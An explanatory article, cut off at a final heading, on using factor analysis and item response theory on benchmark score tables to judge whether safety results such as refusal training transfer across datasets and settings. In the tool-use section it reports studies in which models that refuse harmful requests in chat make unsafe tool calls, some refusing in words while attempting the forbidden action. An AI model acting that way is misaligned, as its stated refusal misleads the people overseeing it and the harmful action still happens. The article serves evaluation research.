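# Using the latent factor structure of benchmarks to predict where safety evidence transfers

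## What it means for safety evidence to transfer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers of large language models run dozens of benchmarks on each model, some for capabilities such as mathematics and some for safety. Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that psychologists first developed for human test scores, can reduce the scores of many models to a few factors, which are unobserved dimensions along which models differ on several benchmarks. A skill cluster is a group of benchmarks whose scores move together more than overall ability alone would explain.

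Safety evidence (a result about how a model behaves, a safety test's score, or the measured effect of a mitigation) always comes from particular datasets, and there are now a great many. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* If those benchmarks fall into clusters, a result on a few benchmarks in a cluster might hold for the rest, in which case testers wouldn't have to run them all.

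Suppose a developer trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. This training is a mitigation, meaning a change intended to make a model behave more safely, such as training or filtering. It works well on the developer's refusal dataset. But customers will also use the model to write code, answer medical questions and operate tools, such as functions that send payments or fetch patient records, and the dataset contains no examples of these uses.

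How well refusal in text transfers to code depends heavily on the model. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, separate requests for information about malicious software ("How does a keylogger work?") from requests for the software itself ("Write me a keylogger"). They cite their own unpublished study, in which thirteen coding models refused almost all the requests for information but complied far more often with matching requests for code. The gap in compliance ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. Because all thirteen scored near the ceiling on requests for information, a developer could hardly have used that score to tell whether a model's gap was small or large.

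Medicine looks similar. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Of two general chat models of about the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.7%. A version of the Llama model with further medical training reached 61.2%. Their main comparison covers only medical scores, so it shows how widely general-purpose models differ on medicine but not how well an ordinary refusal score would have predicted those differences.

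### What a benchmark score is evidence of

A refusal score of 95% means that the model refused 95 of every 100 prompts in the set. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions from which the items came. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the items are only one sample from that population, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

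Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, and a request to move money through a banking tool is unlike the questions in a chat dataset. To apply the chat results to the banking tool, the developer has to assume that the dataset measures some wider attribute, perhaps a disposition to decline harmful requests, and that this attribute also governs what the model does with tools. Social scientists call this kind of attribute a construct. It cannot be measured directly, as height can, so it has to be inferred from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its makers say it measures.

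Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate the idea with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, for two reasons. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and models score markedly lower on newly written problems of the same type, probably because the originals had leaked into training data.

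Safety scores carry the same risk, with the added problem that developers train against them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how safety metrics can improve while the property behind them remains uncertain. Refusal training might raise a model's score on a dataset by strengthening a general disposition to decline harmful requests, or by teaching the model to recognise that dataset's phrasing.

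Psychologists have two standard checks for distinguishing such cases. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench, on which models' scores should show some convergence if all four measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things agree less or not at all. A refusal benchmark that ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge quiz is probably measuring something other than refusal.

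Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks that share a label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. This is unsurprising given BBQ's questions, such as which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue. A model can get that wrong through either prejudice or careless reading. A concept like bias may also have several parts that need not go together, and Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Even if the tests are well made, a developer may find that two datasets with "refusal" in the title have little to do with each other.

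A review by Bean and colleagues shows how often benchmark authors make these checks. They screened 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The reviewers note that alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often have contested definitions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

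The figure most relevant to transfer is that 53.4% of the papers presented some evidence of construct validity, so some papers do justify claims beyond their own dataset. The bar was low, though, since an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want could count. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed for convergent validity, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The review is also limited by moderate agreement between reviewers (a mean kappa of 0.524 on the 46 papers that two people read, where 1 is perfect agreement) and by a sample that leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

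People who use a typical safety benchmark usually have to work out for themselves where its scores stop applying. Of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 34% stated which risks they left out, and about 38% based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard. The review also found that 81% covered only risks that the designers had specified in advance, 79% relied mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, and 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges.

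### Predictive transfer and intervention transfer

People may mean either of two things when they say that a safety result transfers. In what follows, S_A(m) is the score of model m on test A, and S_B(m) is its score on test B.

Predictive transfer is the extent to which knowing S_A(m) helps predict S_B(m) across a population of models. Researchers usually measure it by correlating the two across models, which does not require altering any model.

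Intervention transfer concerns a single model before and after a mitigation. If m′ is the model after the mitigation, the effect on A is S_A(m′) − S_A(m) and the effect on B is S_B(m′) − S_B(m). The mitigation transfers if it improves B as well as A. Testing this requires an experiment, preferably with several training runs and a check that the model still performs its ordinary tasks.

These two questions can have different answers. Among schoolchildren, height predicts vocabulary fairly well because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Tool use is an example closer to the developer's problem, and there too the evidence suggests different answers to the two questions.

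Refusal in chat is a poor predictor of how a model behaves with tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests, first in plain conversation and then with tools available and an instruction to use them. Refusal fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, while Gemma-4-12B, which refused at almost the same rate in chat, still refused 78.0% of requests with tools. The rank correlation between the two conditions, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.24, where 1 would mean an identical order. Eight models are too few to estimate this correlation precisely, and seven of them refused at least 89% of requests in chat, which left little variation to predict from. A developer looking at a nearly saturated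 refusal score faces the same difficulty.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. Across five models, the share ranged from 10% to 52%. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B refused about equally often in chat (76% and 75% of the time), but their shares were 23% and 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest share, but it seldom used tools, and every call it did make on a harmful request was unsafe. The problem extends beyond small open models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already found it in six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in writing and attempted the forbidden call anyway.

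Despite these results, text-only refusal training can reduce harmful tool use in some models. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, without any tool calls. They then tested whether the models would fetch a web page to help with 296 other harmful requests. The rate of such calls dropped sharply in three models, by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B had shown the steepest drop in refusal between chat and tools in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues.

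Results for the other four models were inconclusive. Two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one lost a good part of its legitimate tool use. When a model has mostly stopped using tools, we can't tell from a drop in harmful calls whether it is refusing them. Nawal and colleagues ran one training recipe once per model, on models of at most 12 billion parameters, and they treat the result as a pilot. It does show that a mitigation can transfer to a setting where the corresponding score is a bad predictor.

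### Three policies for validation

The most cautious way for a developer to decide what to test next is to validate per dataset, which means running the mitigated model on every dataset that matters and claiming nothing about the others. This assumes only that new items will resemble the old ones. The expense grows with the number of datasets, models and versions of the mitigation, but it can be modest for simple tests. Desai and colleagues spent about 1,050 hours of H200 chip time on their whole collection, which averages well under an hour for each pairing of a model with a benchmark, excluding any fees for closed models. However, they capped each benchmark at 1,000 items and left out those that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation, which are more expensive to run. The more serious limitation is that the policy offers no guidance about tasks for which no dataset exists.

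Another policy is to validate separately for each intended use. The developer starts with the deployment, such as a hospital assistant with access to records, and builds tests to match. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a theoretical basis for this policy, the measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument-based account, in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score and never to a test by itself. The evaluator states the intended inference and the conditions under which it would hold, then gathers evidence for and against those conditions. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework (2026) similarly lets evaluators tailor an assessment to each application.

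Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why shortcuts around this work tend to fail. One study may support the inference from a benchmark to a capability, and another may support a claim about a deployed product. Together they may still not support an inference from the benchmark to the product, because the system, the population or the outcome has changed between the two studies. Reynolds cites vendors of legal-research tools who advertised them as free of hallucination based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

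Testing by use takes a lot of work because someone has to make the tests. Cartagena and Teixeira needed mock tools, planted personal data and rules for forbidden actions in each of six professional domains, and Li and colleagues put their medical queries through several rounds of human revision. The policy also requires the developer to know the uses in advance, which is reasonable to expect for a hospital assistant but not for a general-purpose model that millions of people will put to uses of their own.

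As a compromise, a developer can validate by cluster, testing a sample of datasets from each skill cluster and extending the result to the rest of that cluster. With forty datasets in eight clusters, testing two from each takes sixteen runs instead of forty, and the evidence for a cluster also applies to any new dataset that belongs to it. This policy assumes that evaluators can assign datasets to clusters from scores, since the results of Desai and colleagues rule out assigning them by name, and that the clusters stay the same as new models arrive. Both assumptions concern predictive transfer, and evaluators can test them with a large enough table of scores. When the evidence is about a mitigation, the policy also assumes that training changes scores across a cluster's datasets together. This assumption concerns intervention transfer, so scores from models that never received the mitigation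 cannot settle it.

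## How factors are extracted from a table of scores

To look for clusters, an analyst starts with a table that has one row for each language model and one column for each benchmark. These tables usually have gaps, because developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models and many newer benchmarks didn't exist when the older models came out. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but could fill only 42% of the cells. An analyst can either drop every model with a gap or calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from the models that have scores on both. Dropping models left Krakauer with 19 models for a set of five benchmarks.

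### From scores to correlations

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely models' scores vary, so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of +1 means one standard deviation above the average model in the table. If z_j(m) is the standardised score of model m on benchmark j, and N is the number of models, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is the sum of z_j(m) × z_k(m) over all models, divided by N − 1. The correlation is positive when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other.

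Suppose a developer has scores for many models on two tests of refusal in chat, C1 and C2, and two tests of safe tool use, T1 and T2. The correlations between the tests, which are invented, are as follows.

| | C1 | C2 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| T2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Squaring the correlation between two scores gives the share of one score's variance (its spread across models) that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. C1 therefore predicts 64% of the variance of C2, the other chat test, but only 16% of the variance of each tool test, T1 and T2. Running C2 as well raises the share for each tool test to only about 18%. If the developer runs C1 and T1 instead, the two scores predict about 65% of the variance of each remaining test.

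### Components and factors

The correlations among four benchmarks are easy to inspect by eye, but forty benchmarks have 780 correlations, so the analyst needs a method to summarise them. The simplest is principal component analysis, which replaces the scores with weighted sums of them, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models, given that the squared weights add up to 1. The second varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is called its eigenvalue.

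In the example, the first component gives all four tests a weight of 0.5. Its variance, or eigenvalue, is 0.25 times the sum of all sixteen entries in the table, or 0.25 × 10.4 = 2.6. The second component is the contrast between the chat tests and the tool tests, with an eigenvalue of 1.0. The last two are the differences within each pair, C1 minus C2 and T1 minus T2, with eigenvalues of 0.2 each. Four standardised scores have a total variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.6/4, or 65%, of it.

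The table contains two clusters, but a reader who saw only the 65% might well conclude that the four tests measure one thing. Krakauer also reports an "effective dimensionality", which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and 4 when four components share it equally. For these eigenvalues it is 16/7.84, or about 2.04.

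Factor analysis starts from a claim about where the scores come from. In words, scores = loadings × factors + error. For one model and one benchmark, with k factors, this is

z_j(m) = l_j1 f_1(m) + … + l_jk f_k(m) + e_j(m)

where f_1(m) is model m's position on the first factor, l_j1 is the loading of benchmark j on that factor, and e_j(m) is the error. The error covers everything that affects this benchmark and no other, such as wrong answer keys, an awkward output format or plain chance.

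As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out, principal component analysis amounts to the factor equation with the error set to zero, so the quirks of each benchmark have to go into the components. In the example, two components account for 90% of each test's variance, whereas two factors account for 80% and leave 20% as error. The difference matters when predicting a fifth test, because the quirks of the first four won't recur there.

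### Rotation and the naming of factors

The correlations don't determine a unique set of factors. An analyst can replace two factors with two mixtures of them, adjust the loadings to compensate, and reproduce exactly the same correlations. Statisticians call this rotation because it is like turning the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are. Here are three solutions for the four tests.

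| Solution | Loadings of C1 and C2 on factors 1 and 2 | Loadings of T1 and T2 on factors 1 and 2 | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.77 and 0.45 | 0.77 and −0.45 | 0 |
| Rotated, factors kept uncorrelated | 0.86 and 0.23 | 0.23 and 0.86 | 0 |
| Rotated, factors allowed to correlate | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.5 |

Apart from rounding, every row implies a correlation of 0.8 within pairs and 0.4 across them, so more data on these tests could not show that one row is better than another. Analysts usually choose the row that is easiest to read, with each benchmark loading strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the rest. This tends to require correlated factors, as in the last row, where a chat factor and a tool factor correlate at 0.5. Oblimin rotation is a common method for this.

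The same correlations also fit a model in which every test has a loading of 0.63 on a general factor and 0.63 on a factor specific to its pair. In this model, the general factor explains 40% of each test's variance, the pair factor 40% and error 20%. The first component's 65% combines 40 points from the general factor, 20 from the pair factors and 5 from error. The size of the first component is therefore a poor measure of how much the general factor explains.

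After factor analysis produces the loadings, the analyst has to name the factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the main ability it tests, and the team then named each factor after the tasks that loaded on it. They called one factor "reasoning", which suits its loading of 0.96 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. But its highest loading, 1.03, is for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions that Burnell had labelled domain knowledge. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.) Two deductive reasoning tasks loaded on "reasoning" at just 0.40 and 0.28, while a toxic comment detection task, labelled comprehension, loaded at 0.83 on "reasoning" and 0.11 on "comprehension".

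Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may mainly reflect complex inductive reasoning. Another analyst might have named it after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, because instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on it (a correlation of 0.44). The loadings would be the same under either name, so an evaluator who sees a factor called "refusal" or "honesty" should check which benchmarks load on it before assuming that it covers a new dataset.

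All of this is exploratory factor analysis, in which every benchmark may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst fixes some loadings at zero in advance, for example by requiring C1 and C2 to load only on a chat factor. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) prefers confirmatory analysis because researchers interpret exploratory factors after the fact, so those interpretations are never tested against the data. A proposed cluster of benchmarks is more convincing if researchers specified it before seeing the scores.

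### Choosing the number of factors

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it carries more variance than a single benchmark. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that this rule regularly keeps too many, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when no factor exists. In the example, the second eigenvalue is exactly 1.0, so whether the rule keeps that component would depend on sampling noise.

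In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed a remedy called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, with no relationships between the columns, and calculates their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than the first eigenvalues of the random tables, then compares the second component with their second eigenvalues, and continues until a component fails. Horn used the average of the random eigenvalues for each comparison. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) reports that later analysts often use the 95th percentile instead, and that a popular version makes the random tables by shuffling each column of the real one.

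For the four tests, this procedure would usually keep one component. Four unrelated columns would have four eigenvalues of 1 if the number of models were unlimited. With a limited number, the eigenvalues spread out, so the second-largest is typically a little above 1, and the observed value of 1.0 falls below that. The eigenvalues must add up to 4 and the first is 2.6, which leaves little for a real second dimension. *Searching for G*, an analysis of a human reasoning test, notes that the component version tends to keep a single component when the factors correlate highly. Scores on most benchmarks rise together, so analysts of language models should expect the same problem.

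Another version of parallel analysis uses factors instead of components. It replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with an estimate of the variance each benchmark shares with the others, as *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* describes. In the example, the true shared variance is 0.8, and putting it on the diagonal changes the eigenvalues to 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0. Random tables have almost no shared variance, so their second eigenvalue is close to zero. The example's second eigenvalue of 0.8 is larger, so the analyst keeps both factors.

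Even so, the component version has often done better than the factor version in simulations, and *Searching for G* warns that the factor version can mislead when loadings are below 0.4. It adds that both versions have trouble with fewer than 500 test-takers. Few studies of language models include that many. The choice of version can change how many factors are kept. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied both to eight safety benchmarks, and the component version kept two factors while the factor version kept three.

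Fit indices approach the question differently, by measuring how far the correlations implied by a given number of factors are from the observed ones. Both of the common indices start from χ², a measure of misfit that grows with the number of models, and from the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of values the analyst had to estimate to reproduce them. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom:

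RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit with that of a baseline in which no benchmarks correlate, marked here with a zero:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

By convention, a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10 are acceptable, and 0.95 and 0.06 are excellent. If the four-test correlations came from 100 models, a single factor would give a CFI of about 0.65 and an RMSEA of about 0.63, a very poor fit. Two correlated factors, one for each pair, would fit perfectly. The perfect fit is informative only because the analyst has fixed half the loadings at zero, which leaves five values to estimate from six correlations. An exploratory analysis with two factors can match almost any table of four tests, so real studies need more benchmarks per factor.

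Good fit can also be hard to achieve with few models. Burnell and colleagues found three factors that accounted for 82% of the variance, but the factor solution fit poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26). They attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples.

Prediction is the most relevant check for transfer. The analyst hides some scores, fits the factors to the rest, and keeps the number of factors that best predicts the hidden scores. Adding factors never worsens the fit to the visible scores, but it improves the predictions only if the added factors capture patterns that recur in the hidden scores. Hiding scattered cells tests whether the factors can fill gaps in a table, but the developer needs to predict results on tests that nobody has run, so hiding a whole benchmark is a closer match.

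*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compared how well factors and components predict scores on held-out tasks, using 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. For each task in turn, the thesis estimated five capabilities from the other 18, learned how they related to the held-out task from the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 with factors and 1.473 with components, and factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and the factor version also used each model's size. The error term makes sense in principle, but this comparison doesn't show that it improves predictions.

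### From benchmarks to single items

A benchmark total hides which items a model passed. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, works with the individual passes and fails. The most common version for language models has two parameters for each item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. On a safety benchmark, a model normally passes an item by answering safely, so θ describes a tendency more than a skill.

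On an item with b = 1 and a = 2, a model with θ = 1 has an even chance of passing. A model with θ = 2 passes with probability σ(2), or 88%, and a model with θ = 0 passes with probability σ(−2), or 12%, so the item separates the models with θ = 2 and θ = 0 well. If a were 0.5, their chances would be 62% and 38%, and a single answer would reveal little about which of them gave it.

A pass on an item with discrimination a = 2 counts twice as much as a pass on an item with a = 1, so two models with the same number of passes can have different estimated abilities. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, saw this effect in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On its politics questions, models with similar averages fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from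 Mistral. Weighting the averages by discrimination nearly merged the bands.

The formula assumes that a single ability governs every item. Takayama and Shimizu found this far more plausible for some MMLU subjects than for others. In high school psychology the first eigenvalue was almost 13 times the second, but in abstract algebra it was only 1.7 times as large. Multidimensional IRT drops the assumption by giving each model several abilities and each item a loading on each of them:

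P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + … + a_kθ_k + d)

where d is the item's overall easiness. Suppose one model has abilities (2, −1) and another has (−1, 2). On an item with loadings (1, 1) and d = 0, both pass 73% of the time. On an item with loadings (2, 0), the first passes 98% of the time and the second 12%. No single ability score could describe both results. As in ordinary factor analysis, exploratory dimensions can rotate freely and need a human reading.

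In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) chose the number of dimensions for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by predicting hidden responses. In each of five rounds, they hid a random fifth of the responses from 81 models to 398 items and scored the predictions by log-loss, for which lower is better. With one dimension, the two-parameter formula had a log-loss of 0.470, meaning it gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63%. With two dimensions, the log-loss fell to 0.287, or 75%, and from three to ten dimensions it stayed between 0.282 and 0.285. These results are evidence against a single dimension, but they don't show how many dimensions there are.

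Much of that drop is due to a weak one-dimensional baseline. With one dimension, a simpler formula that gives every item the same discrimination reached 0.330, and one that adds a minimum chance of passing reached 0.322. The two-dimensional model still predicted better than either, but by much less than in the first comparison.

### Few models and many items

Exam boards estimate the difficulty and discrimination of each test item from thousands of people's answers, but studies of language models usually have far more items than models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, estimated both parameters of each item from 24 pass-or-fail results.

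If only ten models take an item, the five strongest may all pass and the five weakest all fail. A larger a then always fits better, because it brings the curve closer to a vertical step between the two groups, so the best estimate of a is infinite. Similarly, if every model passes an item, the best estimate of b is minus infinity. With hundreds of models, a few strong ones would probably fail the first item and a few weak ones would pass it, and these exceptions would give its curve a finite slope.

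Adding items doesn't solve the problem, because each new item adds its own parameters to estimate. In simulations with 25 to 1,000 models, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase N.

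*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that the two-parameter fit did not converge with 15 models. Abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where most values would normally lie within about 3 of zero. The researchers had constrained the discriminations to keep them reasonable, so the abilities and difficulties became extreme instead.

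The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which parameter values are plausible. The estimate is then a compromise between the prior and the responses. If an item happens to split ten models perfectly, its estimated discrimination is fairly high instead of infinite. The prior hardly changes the estimates for items with plenty of informative responses.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much priors help. They randomly split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both tests of refusal. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Part of the improvement comes from the priors making the first estimates less extreme, as they are meant to, so the higher figures don't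 show that the items picked with priors were better.

Fitting several dimensions makes the shortage worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' multidimensional fit had up to 25,000 parameters for 134 models, so they relied mainly on a two-stage method. They first used the two-parameter formula to estimate one ability per model on each benchmark. They then ran an ordinary factor analysis on a models-by-benchmarks table of those abilities instead of raw scores. The method assumes that each item depends on only one ability. If a benchmark measures two, its column in the table mixes them, and the factor analysis cannot separate them.

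## Whether capabilities form one factor or several clusters

Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to several tables of capability scores and reported from one to eight factors. The two earliest studies seemed to disagree. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and found three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, which is predicting the next word of a text (31%), and reasoning (17%). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests.

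Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four clusters beneath it: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73. But fitting the four-cluster structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but one factor fit the correlations poorly and two fit only slightly better.

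The final model has a general factor for all 12 tests and a smaller factor, with an average loading of 0.50, for the tests of knowledge and reading. It fits acceptably (CFI 0.984, RMSEA 0.089), but it was chosen after the data had been examined, and three pairs of tests had to be allowed to correlate for reasons outside the factors. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, so the range of tasks was narrow. The 65.6% figure therefore comes from a model that includes a cluster of knowledge and reading tests as well as a general factor, and from tests that probably correlate more strongly with each other than a broader selection would.

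### Larger and newer tables

Some later studies have found an even more dominant general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. Krakauer found a first component that accounted for 90% of the variance, though only for 19 models and five benchmarks.

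*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) looks for clusters within a single benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions in eight subject areas. It analyses 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions. With the general factor removed, questions from the same subject correlated hardly more than questions from different subjects, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the three main components. Separate scores for subjects such as biology and computer science would therefore add little information to the total score. However, the models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, and some of those correct answers must have been guesses, which would tend to hide any clusters.

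*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports weak evidence of a second dimension. The first component explains about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The second is borderline in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The paper's title refers to this component because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Many benchmark scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in with estimates from the five most similar models. These estimates follow patterns in the existing scores, so the real scores may be less orderly.

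In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) also found two dimensions in an 84-by-133 table of public scores. They say this two-dimensional structure is a property of the current snapshot and could change with future models.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, reported the most factors. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they named with the help of two language models:

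- general language understanding
- entailment and bias
- long-document comprehension
- instruction following and generation
- specialist question answering
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

A task's format was often a poor predictor of which factor it loaded on. MNLI and QNLI both test entailment (whether one text follows from another), but they loaded on different factors. A set of mathematics problems and a summarisation test both loaded on the precision factor.

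Maimon and colleagues measured how far their eight factors moved, as an angle from 0° (identical) to 90° (unrelated), when they changed the data or the number of factors. Removing a random 30% of the models moved the factors by less than 14°, and removing any one task moved them by at most 2.4°. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight moved by at most 26°.

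These are good signs that the eight factors summarise this table reliably, but weaker evidence that there are eight skills. Maimon and colleagues chose the number by combining a target of 85% of the variance with the old rule of keeping factors whose eigenvalues exceed 1, which tends to keep too many. Even in a random table of this size, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3. Removing models at random also leaves others from the same period in the sample. When Maimon and colleagues fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and applied them to newer ones, the prediction error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42.

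The social and ethical judgement factor sounds the most relevant to safety, but it is poorly defined. Its strongest positive loading is only 0.38, on detecting toxic comments, so it explains about 14% of the variance between models on that task. A developer could not treat a model's score on this factor as a measure of the model's ethics.

In September 2026, analysts extended Epoch AI's capability index, which gives each model a single score, to four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the cells in their table had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the analysts assumed that human experts, whom they included as test-takers, do at least as well as other people on every axis, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. No frontier model had taken the tests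 that most clearly define the fourth axis, so that axis may partly reflect the age of the tests.

| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis, correlated factors | Three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor (65.6%) and one cluster |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Factor analysis, uncorrelated factors | Eight factors |
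| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 on, models with at least eight scores | Principal components, gaps filled | One component (about half) and a borderline second |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | One component (90%) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84-by-133 table | Matrix completion | Two dimensions |
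| Sharma and colleagues | 29 models, 428 items | Item response theory | One factor, no subject clusters |

### How a general factor and clusters fit together

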